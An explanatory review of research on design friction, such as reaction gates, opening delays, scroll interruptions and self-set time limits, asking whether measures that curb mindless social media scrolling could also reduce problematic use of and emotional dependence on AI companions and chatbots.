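# Does friction that curbs mindless scrolling also curb dependence on AI companions and chatbots?

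## What friction is, and what it would have to do in a chat product

Design friction is a deliberate obstacle in an interface that slows, interrupts or redirects what the user is doing, such as the confirmation box that appears before a computer deletes a file. For about a decade, researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software, have proposed such obstacles to reduce the hours people lose to social media feeds. A more recent worry is that some people come to rely on chatbots for comfort or company and then struggle to do without them. The remedies under discussion are similar, mostly pauses, reminders and time limits. Whether they can work depends on how friction affects behaviour and on which aspect of chatbot use they are meant to reduce.

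### Why designers remove friction, and why some put it back

Designers usually treat friction as a fault and remove it, because a user who meets a point of difficulty may get frustrated and leave. *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and Cecchinato, 2016) gives this as the standard argument before arguing against part of it. Companies also have a financial reason to remove friction. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how most large social media companies make posting and reading as quick and effortless as they can, because their advertising revenue comes from engagement.

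The legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, list "eliminate friction" among the mantras of digital design and use online contracts as a cautionary example. One click on "I agree" creates a binding agreement, reading the terms would waste the user's time, and clicking without reading becomes routine. They suggest small obstacles, such as a question that checks whether the user has understood the most important terms. But friction takes time and effort, so they do not want it everywhere. They compare it to speed bumps, which towns put on some residential streets but nobody wants on every road. Garland and colleagues use the same comparison to make a wider case for friction on social media, where they think it could reduce polarisation, disinformation and toxic content without censorship.

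A *microboundary* is a small piece of friction meant to interrupt an automatic action and leave a moment for reflection. Cox and colleagues liken it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still spend the money, but has to wait for the ice to melt and may reconsider. They also describe office workers who keep work and personal email in separate phone apps, so that checking personal messages on a Saturday night does not lead to answering work email. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thought, which runs most daily behaviour, from slower, deliberate thought, and a microboundary is supposed to work by prompting a switch from the first to the second.

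If that is right, what people do with the pause matters more than its length. Studies of lockouts, which block the user from continuing for a set time, fit this. Cox and colleagues cite work in which a brief lockout made people more attentive, and other work in which people used a long one to do something else.

A *reflective gate* requires users to do something that takes thought, such as reacting to a post or stating a purpose, rather than just wait before they can continue. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, built one in 2016 to reduce racial bias in posts about "suspicious persons". It replaced a blank text box with a series of questions and stopped users from proceeding if they described someone only by race. According to Garland and colleagues, Nextdoor found that racial profiling fell by 75 percent, while 50 percent more people abandoned the form. The company never published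 the tests, so their account relies on press coverage and former employees. If a product's aim were to get people to stop, some of that abandonment would count as success, though a company that earns money from use might disagree.

Microboundaries and gates overlap. In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) made people react to each post in a feed before they could see the next one. They call this a microboundary, but it also works as a gate.

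### Infinite scroll and the absorbed user

Friction on social media has mostly targeted *infinite scroll*, a feed design that automatically loads new content as the user moves down, so the feed has no natural end. Ruiz and colleagues cite research linking this design to long sessions and to regret afterwards.

Psychologists call the state that such a feed encourages *normative dissociation*, which is ordinary absorption in an activity, with reduced self-awareness, sense of time and memory of what was seen. "Normative" distinguishes it from the dissociation that psychiatrists treat. A driver who remembers nothing of a long, empty stretch of motorway has experienced it. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Baughan, Zhang and colleagues looked for it on social media by building Chirp, an app through which 43 people read their own Twitter accounts for four weeks. The app occasionally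 asked how far they agreed that they were using it without really paying attention, and 18 agreed at least once. That may be an undercount, since the prompt first appeared after only three minutes of use, when few people would have become absorbed.

On this account, friction makes sense because people absorbed in a feed lack the self-awareness they need to decide to stop. Telling them to show more self-control therefore does little good, and something outside them has to interrupt the scrolling.

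Absorption can also be welcome. People seek it in films, novels and games, and it can lower stress and improve mood. Baughan and colleagues distinguish *flow states*, in which people lose themselves in something meaningful and feel better for it, from *zone states*, such as that of a gambler who leaves the machine feeling drained. One Chirp participant thought half an hour of Twitter could be like half an hour with a book. Friction that interrupts all absorption would interrupt flow states as well as zone states.

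The European Commission has taken up the same ideas. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to infinite scroll among other features, saying that a constant supply of new content shifts users into "autopilot mode". It also criticized TikTok's screen-time tools as easy to dismiss, with "limited friction". In July it published a similar finding about Meta, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Both findings are preliminary and concern feeds.

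### Companion products and general assistants

In a chatbot, a *turn* is one message from the user and the model's reply, and a *session* lasts from when the user opens the product to when they leave it. Designers could add friction to a turn, such as a delay before the reply, or to a session, such as a reminder after an hour.

Chat products come in two broad kinds. A *companion product*, such as Replika, is meant for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. People use a *general assistant*, such as ChatGPT, mostly for tasks and information, but sometimes for emotional support. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites an analysis in which therapy and companionship were among the prominent uses of generative AI. The paper concludes that emotional use now extends well beyond companion apps, although such use seems to cluster among the more engaged users. A friction requirement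 for companion apps alone would therefore miss some of the people it was meant for.

Chatbots also resemble feeds in that using them can do people good. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness. It also describes research on longer use, in which people who turned to a companion out of loneliness could end up more cut off from their offline relationships.

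*Engagement optimisation* means designing or training a product to raise measures such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. This is routine on social media, where Baughan and colleagues describe designers whose task is to maximise time on site and return visits. For a companion product, it would mean shaping the character and its replies so that people write more, stay longer and return to the same character every day. For a general assistant, it would more likely mean getting people to bring it more of their tasks, or to carry on after it has answered the original question. Time spent is an ambiguous measure for an assistant, because a long session can mean that it failed to solve the problem. Where friction could work also depends on how chatbots keep their users, which is a separate question.

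### Heavy use, problematic use and emotional dependence

Discussions of chatbot "addiction" tend to conflate three things. *Heavy use* means spending many hours or sending many messages. *Problematic use* is hard for the person to control and harms their sleep, work, study or relationships. *Emotional dependence* means needing the chatbot for comfort or company and feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

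Heavy use, loss of control and emotional attachment can occur separately, as three imaginary users show. A translator keeps a general assistant open for seven hours a day, closes it at six and doesn't think about it until morning. A student writes stories with a role-play bot for ninety minutes a night, starting at one in the morning. He has deleted the app four times and is failing a course, but he has no attachment to this bot and any other would do. A widow talks to her companion for fifteen minutes each evening. She sleeps well and sees her friends, yet she was miserable all day when a fault took the service offline.

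The translator is only a heavy user, the student's use is problematic, and the widow is emotionally dependent. A legal cap of an hour a day would cut off the translator, who needs no help. It would shorten the student's nightly use by half an hour, and the widow would never notice it.

Users' accounts support this. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, one user described near-daily use while "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". The paper identifies dependence by what the chatbot displaced, not by frequency alone. This report calls that problematic use, though researchers' terms vary. Distress can also arise while the product is working normally. A user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was disappointed that a companion had stopped sending the gifts, flowers and poems it used to send, which a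 measure of time spent would not detect.

Questionnaires do better, though not always. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares existing scales with young adults' own reports of AI dependence and finds mismatches, particularly about time spent. Some items directly measure emotional dependence, such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Others are less clear, such as "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbots", which comes from a scale of problematic use. Absorption by itself involves neither a loss of control nor any harm, and a novelist who is content with their chatbot use might well agree with the item.

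Some researchers borrow from the study of behavioural addiction instead. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) starts from a common framework with six features: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes growing amounts to satisfy, causes withdrawal when it stops, creates conflict, and returns after attempts to quit. According to the paper, earlier work had not examined whether this framework fits young people's chatbot use.

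### From an interruption to lower dependence

For friction to carry over from feeds to chatbots, four things have to be true:

1. The friction interrupts an automatic act.
2. The interruption changes how much people use the product, or how they use it.
3. That change lowers dependence.
4. The effect lasts.

Later sections test these links. Success at one does not prove that the next will hold, and in some social media research the earlier links held but a later one failed.

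One version of the app Chirp made users sort the accounts they followed into lists and read those instead of a single endless feed. People reading from lists reported less dissociation. But Baughan told Yuhas, in an interview for *Why Social Media Makes People Unhappy*, that the lists had no significant effect on time spent in the app. Baughan found this encouraging because it suggested that a company could make its product less numbing without losing much revenue. The result also means that reducing dissociation was not enough to get people to use the app less.

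Friction can also change use without changing the outcome that matters. Garland and colleagues describe a computer simulation of misinformation in which pauses and comprehension quizzes reduced sharing but hardly improved the quality of what was shared, unless they were combined with reminders of community standards. Simulated sharing is very different from attachment to a chatbot, but the same problem could easily arise in a chat product, where messages and minutes are much easier to measure than dependence. If a delay before each reply cut the widow's fifteen minutes to ten, the company would record a one-third drop in use, but she might miss her companion as much as before.

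Durability is the hardest of the four to establish, because testing it takes months and most experiments are short. Cox and colleagues left open whether people get used to microboundaries they meet often, a serious worry for any obstacle that appears many times a day. They also asked whether it matters that users choose the obstacle themselves. The office workers with two mail apps had set up their own, and a time limit imposed by a company or legislature may not work the same way.

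## Making people react to each post before the next one appears

Ruiz and colleagues built and compared two versions of a fictitious social media app, with the same posts in the same order. One version used infinite scroll. The other showed the next post only after the user pressed a button beside the current one. The choices were "Like", "Congratulations!", "Inspiring!", "Love it!" and, for anyone who did not want to react, "not interested". A single "next" button would also have stopped the scrolling, but the researchers wanted people to pause and pick the reaction that fitted what they had read.

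Thirty university students aged 21 to 31 took part, fifteen using each version. Each student browsed 30 posts adapted from Reddit, on subjects such as cooking, yoga and personal development. (People in a pilot had found 50 posts overwhelming.) The team asked the students to browse as they would in any social media app and did not tell them that a memory test would follow.

People recognise images very well just after seeing them, so the students did a Stroop task to weaken their memories. They saw the name of one colour written in another, such as "yellow" in red, and had to name the colour of the writing. They then looked at 30 posts on a phone, 20 from the feed and 10 new, and marked each one "old" or "new". The study treated poor memory of the posts as a sign of mindless scrolling, because a gap in memory is one symptom of normative dissociation.

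### Scoring the memory test

The team measured recognition with d′ ("d-prime"), which combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of old posts a person correctly calls old, and the false alarm rate is the share of new posts they wrongly call old. The hit rate alone would not be enough, because someone who pressed "old" every time would get all 20 old posts right.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

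Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive numbers and smaller ones become negative. Someone who guesses at random will tend to have equal rates, and so a d′ of about 0. Two invented students show the arithmetic:

| Invented student | Hit rate | z | False alarm rate | z | d′ |
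|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19/20 = 0.95 | 1.645 | 1/10 = 0.10 | −1.282 | 2.93 |
| B | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0.385 | 2/10 = 0.20 | −0.842 | 1.23 |

The real averages were close to these, at 2.89 for students who had to react and 1.20 for students with infinite scroll. If we pair every student in one group with every student in the other, the one who had to react did better in about 86 percent of the pairs.

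Individual scores are rough because the test had only ten new posts. One more false alarm would have lowered student A's score from 2.93 to 2.49. But noise of that kind seems unlikely to produce such a large gap between the groups, so I would treat the memory difference as real for these students and this app.

### Reflection or longer exposure

The students who had to react also took much longer. They spent 8.67 minutes on the 30 posts (about 17 seconds each), while the infinite-scroll group spent 3.33 minutes (about 7 seconds each). Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time might help explain the difference in memory.

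This makes the result hard to interpret. Choosing a reaction may have interrupted the students' autopilot, as the theory of microboundaries predicts. Or they may simply have looked at each post for longer, and would have remembered just as much if a slow connection had held them there. A third possibility is that responding to a post helps people remember it whether or not they were on autopilot. *#foodie* (Zimmerman and Brown-Schmidt, 2020) provides some support for this, since it found in two experiments that commenting on Instagram posts improved people's later memory of them. But writing a comment takes more thought than tapping "Like", so a tap could have a weaker effect.

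Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of reacting from the effect of extra time, because the two groups' times barely overlapped. The student who had to react was slower in about 96 percent of pairs, so almost no students can be compared at equal exposure. A third group that waited 17 seconds at each post and then pressed "next", without choosing a reaction, would have helped. If that group had remembered as much as the students who reacted, the waiting would explain the result.

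Researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences have built something close to that missing condition. SocietyByte's *From Mindless to Mindful* (2026) describes their prototype feed with small loading delays. People they interviewed compared the idea to "simulating bad internet". The researchers were still collecting data in February 2026.

Memory is also an incomplete measure of absorption. Someone engrossed in a thriller can lose track of time and still remember the plot. Making people react to each post might improve their memory of the posts without making them more aware of how long they had been reading. Ruiz and colleagues did not test awareness of time or self-awareness, and they suggest that future studies should.

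The experiment also couldn't show whether friction makes people stop sooner, because the "infinite" feed ended after 30 posts and the students went through all of them. Friction more than doubled the time this took. On a real feed, the effect on time would depend on whether people gave up early or worked through their usual number of posts more slowly.

The experiment measured recognition memory in one sitting and did not measure later use, compulsion or well-being. Even a later drop in use would not have shown whether well-being improved. *The CAST-framework* (2026) makes the same point about smartphones, where fewer app openings can't by themselves establish better health or daily functioning.

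### How people felt about having to react

Ten of the 15 students who used the gate (67 percent) agreed that it made them pay more attention. Eight (53 percent) found it frustrating, five (33 percent) felt less motivated to keep using the app, and three (20 percent) wanted more social media platforms to work this way. One man said he was a "lurker" who preferred to stay unseen. The "not interested" button was meant for people like him, but it did not prevent the frustration.

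Only the students with the gate answered these questions, so nobody knows how many of the students without it would also have found an unfamiliar app full of strangers' hobbies demotivating.

If the aim is to reduce use, the reaction of the five demotivated students could count as success, as could the abandoned forms at Nextdoor. But people who leave because a button annoys them may not have reflected on anything, and they can open a competing app without the button. An experiment that measured only minutes of use would not distinguish them from people who thought about their use and decided to stop.

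Ruiz and colleagues suggest asking for a reaction every five to ten posts, or letting users choose how often. They also suggest letting users switch the gate off when they want to browse on autopilot. These ideas seem sensible, but the team tested none of them. A gate that appears less often would annoy users less, but it might also help their attention less.

### Giving the feed an end

The Twitter app Chirp relied less on obstruction. Baughan and colleagues gave each participant four versions, one per week. One was plain, one had a redesigned feed, one added a usage page and a time reminder, and one had all of these features. The redesigned feed had lists of accounts and a label that showed when people had reached tweets they had already seen. Setting up the lists took some work, but after that these features mostly gave people a place to stop. One participant said, "The stop criteria is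 built into the list."

People reported less dissociation with lists, and they also reported less when they scrolled into old tweets with the label showing than without it. The evidence for both results is thin, because it comes from people's 1-to-5 ratings of the single statement about not paying attention. The researchers averaged each person's ratings over a day and matched the average to everything the person read that day. If someone answered at breakfast and first saw the label at midnight, the breakfast answer would still count as evidence about the label. Baughan and colleagues say this makes it difficult to tell whether the label caused the difference.

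There was also little dissociation to remove. In the weeks with lists and labels, the average rating was 1.71 out of 5, so people mostly disagreed that they were using the app inattentively. The question itself may have interrupted people slightly, since it prompted them to consider what they were doing in every version, including the plain one.

Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It?*, analysed the same four-week trial, so their paper is not an independent confirmation. Among the 31 people who had used Chirp regularly, the redesigned feed produced a small but statistically significant improvement in how much in control they felt. The usage page and the reminder that appeared after 20 minutes produced none. Six of the 11 people interviewed strongly disliked the reminder, and many interviewees thought such tools would be useful for people with less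 self-control than themselves.

Like the lists, the other changes did not significantly affect how long people spent in the app. The label reduced the time people spent on tweets they had already seen, but interviewees said they spent more time on tweets they valued.

I wouldn't take this as evidence that redesign fails people who want to cut down, because only six of the 31 participants had said beforehand that they wanted to use Twitter less. Another six wanted to use it more, and 19 were happy with how much they used it.

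### Showing people how much they are scrolling

Another approach leaves the feed unchanged and shows people how they are using it. In *Nudging Users Towards Conscious Social Media Use*, Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023) put a small speedometer on top of Instagram, TikTok and Facebook. It showed a higher speed as scrolling became more intense. Tapping it opened a message, which advised a break at the highest level. A second icon turned red when people kept refreshing the page for new posts.

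Seventeen people used the two icons for two weeks. Compulsive refreshing decreased over that time, and people spent more minutes scrolling at a level the app classed as normal. Their total daily minutes did not change significantly.

Unusually, this small study also used an addiction questionnaire. The average score on a short smartphone addiction scale fell from 31.7 to 29.2, and the number of people above the scale's threshold for addiction fell from seven to four. This line of research needs that kind of outcome, but the evidence here is weak because the study had no control group and recruited people who were interested in improving their habits. People who hope to improve, and who know what a study is about, may well report less addiction the second time.

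Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Nudging Users or Redesigning Interfaces?*, reported much larger effects on time spent. Their browser extension darkened the background of Facebook and YouTube as the user scrolled further. They compared this with redesigned home pages that moved recommendations onto separate pages. Fourteen students used the sites normally for a week, then spent a week with each change. Average daily time on Facebook fell from 212.5 minutes to 80 with the darkening and to 67 with the redesign. On YouTube it fell from 287 minutes to 189 with the darkening but rose to 300 with the redesign.

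I'm sceptical of the size of these reductions. Everyone had the normal week first, so anything else that changed over the three weeks, such as coursework, could have contributed. The averages for that first week add up to more than eight hours a day on two websites, so I suspect the extension also counted pages left open in the background. The rise on YouTube is still informative. Monge Roffarello and De Russis think that a page built around search may have led students to watch more deliberately, and the students did scroll less. If they are right, the feature made students' use more deliberate but also slightly longer.

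### Field tests from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the compulsory reactions or a test of them in a real feed. Newer field studies have tried other kinds of friction on people's own accounts.

In the largest study, *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026), 104 people installed an Android app for a week. After someone had scrolled short videos for 15 minutes, the app randomly chose one of three interruptions: a pop-up suggested a break, the video became steadily harder to see, or the phone vibrated more and more. The two gradual interruptions took about three and a half minutes to reach full strength.

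People stopped soonest with the pop-up. But their ratings of it dropped quickly if they didn't act on it immediately, while ratings of the visual version held steady as it intensified. These ratings combined satisfaction and usefulness with measures such as *reactance*, the resistance people feel when a rule or obstacle threatens their freedom to choose.

The type of friction mattered little to people with low impulsivity, who could probably have stopped without much help. Highly impulsive people did best with the pop-up, and Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that the gradual versions may have been too subtle for them. Gentle friction may therefore be a poor fit for the people who struggle most. Because every condition in the study included an interruption, we can compare the three designs but don't know how many people would have stopped after 15 minutes anyway.

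*Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier week-long study of 72 people, examined whether people's circumstances affect how they respond to interruptions. According to the 2026 paper's summary of the study, sleepy people were more willing to accept an interruption but less likely to act on it. That would matter for late-night scrolling, although circumstances made little difference in the larger study.

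*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) came closer to prompting reflection without blocking anything. It describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that occasionally asks viewers whether they want more videos like the current one, suggests topics to avoid, and adjusts the feed to match the answers. Viewers can change how often it asks, much as Ruiz and colleagues recommended for reactions.

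In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to start the process themselves. The group with prompts described more purposeful browsing, and videos they wanted to see made up 49 percent of their feeds, against 20 percent in the other group. They also rated the extension just as easy to use as the other group did. So reflection inside a feed doesn't have to be as irritating as a compulsory button on every post. But Compass changed the videos as well as asking about them, so the better feed may partly explain the more purposeful browsing. Compass was also designed to improve what people watched, and a better feed could easily keep them watching longer.

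### How much of the first link this supports

Ruiz and colleagues provide good evidence that people who must respond to each post slow down and remember more of what they saw. This is slightly weaker than the first step in the argument, that friction interrupts an automatic act, because they did not check whether the students with infinite scroll were scrolling automatically. Those students spent seven seconds per post in an unfamiliar app, which could just as well be ordinary skimming by people with no reason to care about the content.

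The reports from Chirp come closer to measuring the absorption that friction is supposed to interrupt, but they weren't timed precisely enough to establish cause. I think these reports and the field studies together make it likely that a well-placed interruption can bring some people out of absorbed scrolling. I'm much less confident that the reflection matters more than the delay, because none of these studies separates the two.

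It is also still unclear whether people get used to frequent microboundaries, a question Cox and colleagues left open. After pressing "not interested" several hundred times, a user may start doing it automatically, without reading the post. One Chirp user described the time reminder as one more pop-up to click away, like a cookie notice. Ruiz and colleagues do not report how often students pressed "not interested", or whether they sped up towards the thirtieth post, either of which would have given an early hint. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review of research on adolescents, found encouraging short-term results for small barriers to habitual scrolling but little long-term follow-up. None of the experiments described here kept the same friction in place for more than about two weeks. Delays that appear when a person opens an app have been tested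 for longer.

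## Delays when an app opens, and limits on time spent

Friction inside a feed affects only people who are already scrolling. An opening delay takes effect earlier, when someone taps an app's icon, and a time limit takes effect once they have used up their allowed time. The evidence on both is stronger than the evidence on friction inside feeds, mainly because researchers have followed more people for longer.

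### The pause before an app opens

The best-studied opening delay comes from one sec, a phone app that people install themselves and set to interrupt the apps they want to use less. If someone has chosen Instagram, tapping its icon brings up a short message and a full-screen animation that guides them through a slow breath. The animation lasts six seconds by default. They then see figures on their recent use and two buttons, one to open Instagram and one to return to the home screen.

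The wait, the message and the second button could each work differently. The wait gives an impulse time to fade. The message is meant to make the user think about what she is doing. The second button suggests leaving, so she only has to agree instead of thinking of it herself.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks after they started using the app. On average, people abandoned 36 percent of their attempts to open a target app. By the end of the six weeks, they were also making 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first week.

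The two effects multiply. Someone who tried to open Instagram 100 times in the first week would try 63 times in the last. If she turned back from 36 percent of those attempts, she would open the app about 40 times. The paper reports that openings fell by 57 percent overall, which would leave 43. The small difference may mean that people turned back slightly less often towards the end.

The fall in attempts is the more interesting of the two results because it suggests that the habit itself weakened, but it is also harder to interpret. It is measured against the first week on one sec, not the weeks before people installed it. People probably install such an app when they are unusually fed up with their phone use, and some would have cut down anyway. Participants also said that they spent less time on the target apps and were more satisfied with their use, but they had chosen one sec for that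 purpose.

### Which part of the pause does the work

Grüning and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 500 people, using real viral clips from social media, to test the separate effects of the delay, the message and the option to leave. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The option to leave reduced the number of clips people watched by more than the delay did, and the message did not reduce it.

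This partly answers a question the feed experiments left open, whether reflection matters more than delay. The message was the part most obviously aimed at reflection, and it failed. People may still have reflected during the wait or while choosing a button, so reflection can't be ruled out. But the result does suggest that an obstacle works better when it comes with an option to stop. The compulsory reactions in the previous section lacked one, since every button, including "not interested", led to the next post.

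Choosing whether to watch clips in an experiment is different from tapping an icon out of habit, so the ranking of the ingredients could differ on people's own phones. Grüning also has a conflict of interest, since one sec's website describes Grüning as part of its team. That isn't a reason to dismiss the findings, but an independent replication would be very valuable.

### What happens over months

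In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (2024), Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues examined the records of 1,039 people who already used one sec. The records covered 13.4 weeks per person on average and included about 1.3 million attempts to open an app. People donated these records afterward, so they had not known at the time that researchers would examine their use.

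These users could set the delay anywhere from 3 to 60 seconds, and 90 percent used the six-second default at some point. They could also replace the breathing exercise with another task, such as following a dot with a finger or looking at their own face through the front camera. Only two people ever chose to rotate the phone three times, perhaps because it looks odd in public. People seem to choose mostly mild friction when they can set it themselves.

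Overall, people turned back on 33 percent of attempts to open the app, close to the earlier figure. The number of attempts per day fell steeply for about 20 days and then levelled off. People also turned back on a smaller share of attempts as time went on.

Haliburton and colleagues take this as a sign that use became more intentional. If the delay gets rid of mindless taps, the remaining ones are mostly deliberate, and people will want to go through with them. One user said they now usually continued to the app because they had an objective when they tapped it.

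The less encouraging explanation is habituation, meaning that people respond less to the delay as they get used to it. Another user reported that after a couple of months the wait was "something that I have to do to get into Instagram". Usage records alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because in both cases people turn back less often. But habituation doesn't explain why attempts fell, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation. Both could easily be happening at once, even in the same person.

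The long-run averages also need caution because many people had installed one sec only recently, so the figures for later months come from a smaller group of long-standing users. The averages also exclude people who had tried one sec and deleted it. If the delay annoyed those people or never worked for them, the averages overstate how well it would work for everyone who starts.

About 27 percent of users had at least one gap of more than two days without an intervention, which Haliburton and colleagues counted as a break. These breaks were most likely to start on a Friday and end on a Sunday. Attempts to open target apps rose shortly before a break, were high again just after it, and fell within hours once the delay was back. The researchers conclude that the effect does not seem to outlast the friction. This is weak evidence about what would happen if a delay were removed for good, because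 people probably switched one sec off to use Instagram that weekend, and one sec recorded nothing during the break.

Breaks may also become permanent. Haliburton and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for cutting time online. The analysis cast doubt on whether people return to a stricter setting after abandoning it, though the users were optimistic that they would.

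Social media accounted for 81 percent of the attempts that one sec interrupted, and communication apps for only 8 percent. These shares partly reflect how often people open each kind of app, but they also suggest that few people want a delay before their conversations, which is relevant to chat products. Some people who put a delay on Instagram found it awkward because they also got messages from friends there.

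### Limits that people set for themselves

The need for a time limit is harder to explain than the need for an opening delay, because someone who wants to spend only half an hour a day on YouTube could presumably just stop after half an hour. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) explains it with an economic model that has two parts. *Habit formation* means that using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow. *Self-control problems* mean that people use something more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

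Leaving aside what people expect to happen later, the value of using an app in the moment is:

V = u(x, s, p) + γx

- V is how worthwhile the use feels when the moment arrives.
- x is the amount of use, such as minutes on YouTube today.
- s is the habit stock, which past use has built up.
- p is the price of use, including any money a person gives up by using the app.
- u is the value the person would have put on that use in advance.
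- γ (gamma) is temptation, an extra value per minute that appears only in the moment.

If γ, which measures temptation, is zero, people do what they planned. Suppose a man decides in the morning to watch 30 minutes of YouTube that day, because after that another minute won't be worth his time. In the evening, temptation makes each minute seem slightly more worthwhile than he had judged it, so he watches for 45. The extra 15 minutes add to his habit stock, part of which carries over and makes YouTube more appealing the next day, so a small self-control problem can lead to a lot of use.

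The researchers tested for self-control problems by giving people a way to limit their own future use, which someone who isn't tempted has no reason to want. In a separate treatment, they tested for habit by paying people to cut down for a while and checking whether use stayed lower after the payments stopped.

The experiment ran from March to July 2020, and the analysis covers 1,933 American adults with Android phones. Allcott and colleagues recruited them through advertisements that did not mention smartphone use or social media, so they were less self-selected than the users of one sec. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the six targets: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A tracking app recorded their use, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive the payments, the limits, both or neither.

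| | Payment to cut down | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | $2.50 for each hour they cut, for three weeks | The option of a daily limit on each app, for 12 weeks |
| Effect on the six targets | 56 minutes a day less (39 percent) during the payments | 22 minutes a day less (16 percent) on average |
| Later effect | 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, then 12 | 19 minutes less in the final week |
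| Other apps on the phone | No detectable change | 12 minutes a day more |

The effect persisted after the payments ended, which is good evidence of habit formation, although most of it had gone within three weeks. The limits had a smaller effect, but it hardly faded while people had access to them, so novelty is an unlikely explanation.

People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks. Some 89 percent set at least one limit strict enough that it would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Uptake was high given that only 23 percent had started out moderately or very interested in limiting their apps. But the surveys had guided people through choosing a limit for each app and encouraged them to match it to their ideal use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song say in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) that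 simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect.

### Where the saved minutes went

Based on people's earlier level of use, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them. The actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because most versions had a snooze function that gave people more time after a delay, and people used it. Bypassing the limits eliminated more than half of the potential reduction, even though people had chosen their own limits and wanted to keep them.

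People shifted about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set limits, so their total phone use fell by only about 10 minutes a day. They also reported spending about four more minutes a day on the limited services through other devices, although that estimate was only marginally significant.

Whether substitution matters depends on what people switch to. Someone who moves ten minutes from Facebook to a language app might be doing what they wanted, but moving that time from one video feed to another would leave the habit in place. The same could happen when someone switches from one companion product to another. The payments did not cause this kind of substitution, even though they too covered only some apps, and Allcott and colleagues do not explain the difference.

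Using a model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31 percent of the use of these six targets, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22-minute direct effect of the limits because it includes the further drop in use as people's habits weakened over a longer period. The estimate deserves less confidence than the direct effect, which the researchers observed, because it depends on the model's assumptions about demand and habits.

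The averages hide large differences between people. In the same model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people, and more than an hour for 32 percent. A single cap for everyone would inconvenience many in the first group. For adults at least, the 2026 brief favours tools that let people choose how much help they get. It adds that teenagers may show little interest in such tools, because they may not yet have settled views on how much use is good for them.

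### Limits that are easy to dismiss

Most people never encounter limits like those in that experiment. According to the 2026 brief, most built-in tools, such as Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let users override a limit immediately, and few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. A user of the app one sec told Haliburton and colleagues that they had tried screen-time limits and deleted apps, but "always just passed by that" or opened social media in a browser.

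*Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes an experiment with features already on people's iPhones, which the researchers deliberately made easy to opt out of. Old patterns of use began to return after a few days. The researchers considered the ease of opting out both a strength and a limitation, since a nudge without compulsion gives researchers little control over what people do.

TikTok's screen-time reminders are also easy to dismiss, as the European Commission has complained. Meinhardt and colleagues' week-long study of short videos used a pop-up based on the reminders that TikTok and Instagram already show. It appeared once per scrolling session and had a "Dismiss" button. The median time until people stopped scrolling was 7 seconds with the pop-up, 28 with the growing vibration and 56 with the growing visual obstruction.

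So a dismissible reminder seems to help people who are already willing to stop and to do much less for those who dismiss it. In about 14 percent of cases, people who stopped began another session within five minutes that lasted long enough to trigger another interruption. The study did not count shorter sessions, so people may have returned to their feeds more often. But they also received a small payment for each questionnaire they filled in after an interruption, which gave them a reason to go back.

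People who can't relax a stricter limit may be stuck when they need the app, and may then abandon the tool. The 2026 brief calls this a trade-off between commitment and flexibility, and suggests a delay as a compromise. People who reach the limit can have more time, but only after waiting, say, two minutes. If temptation fades quickly, having to wait will make their choice closer to the one they made when they set the limit. The same reasoning could explain why one sec's delay worked even though its message did not.

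This idea ought to be testable with data from the original experiment, because Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people snooze delays of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no snooze at all. As of the June 2026 brief, they were still comparing these groups. The comparison should show whether a longer wait makes people keep to their limits or just give up on the tool.

### When friction makes people push back

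Stronger friction could backfire by provoking reactance, the urge to resist being controlled. Meinhardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often dismissed timers, turned off reminders or abandoned lockout apps because they felt too controlled. They point out that a lockout imposes a limit people did not choose in that moment. People can therefore resent even a limit they set for themselves a few days earlier.

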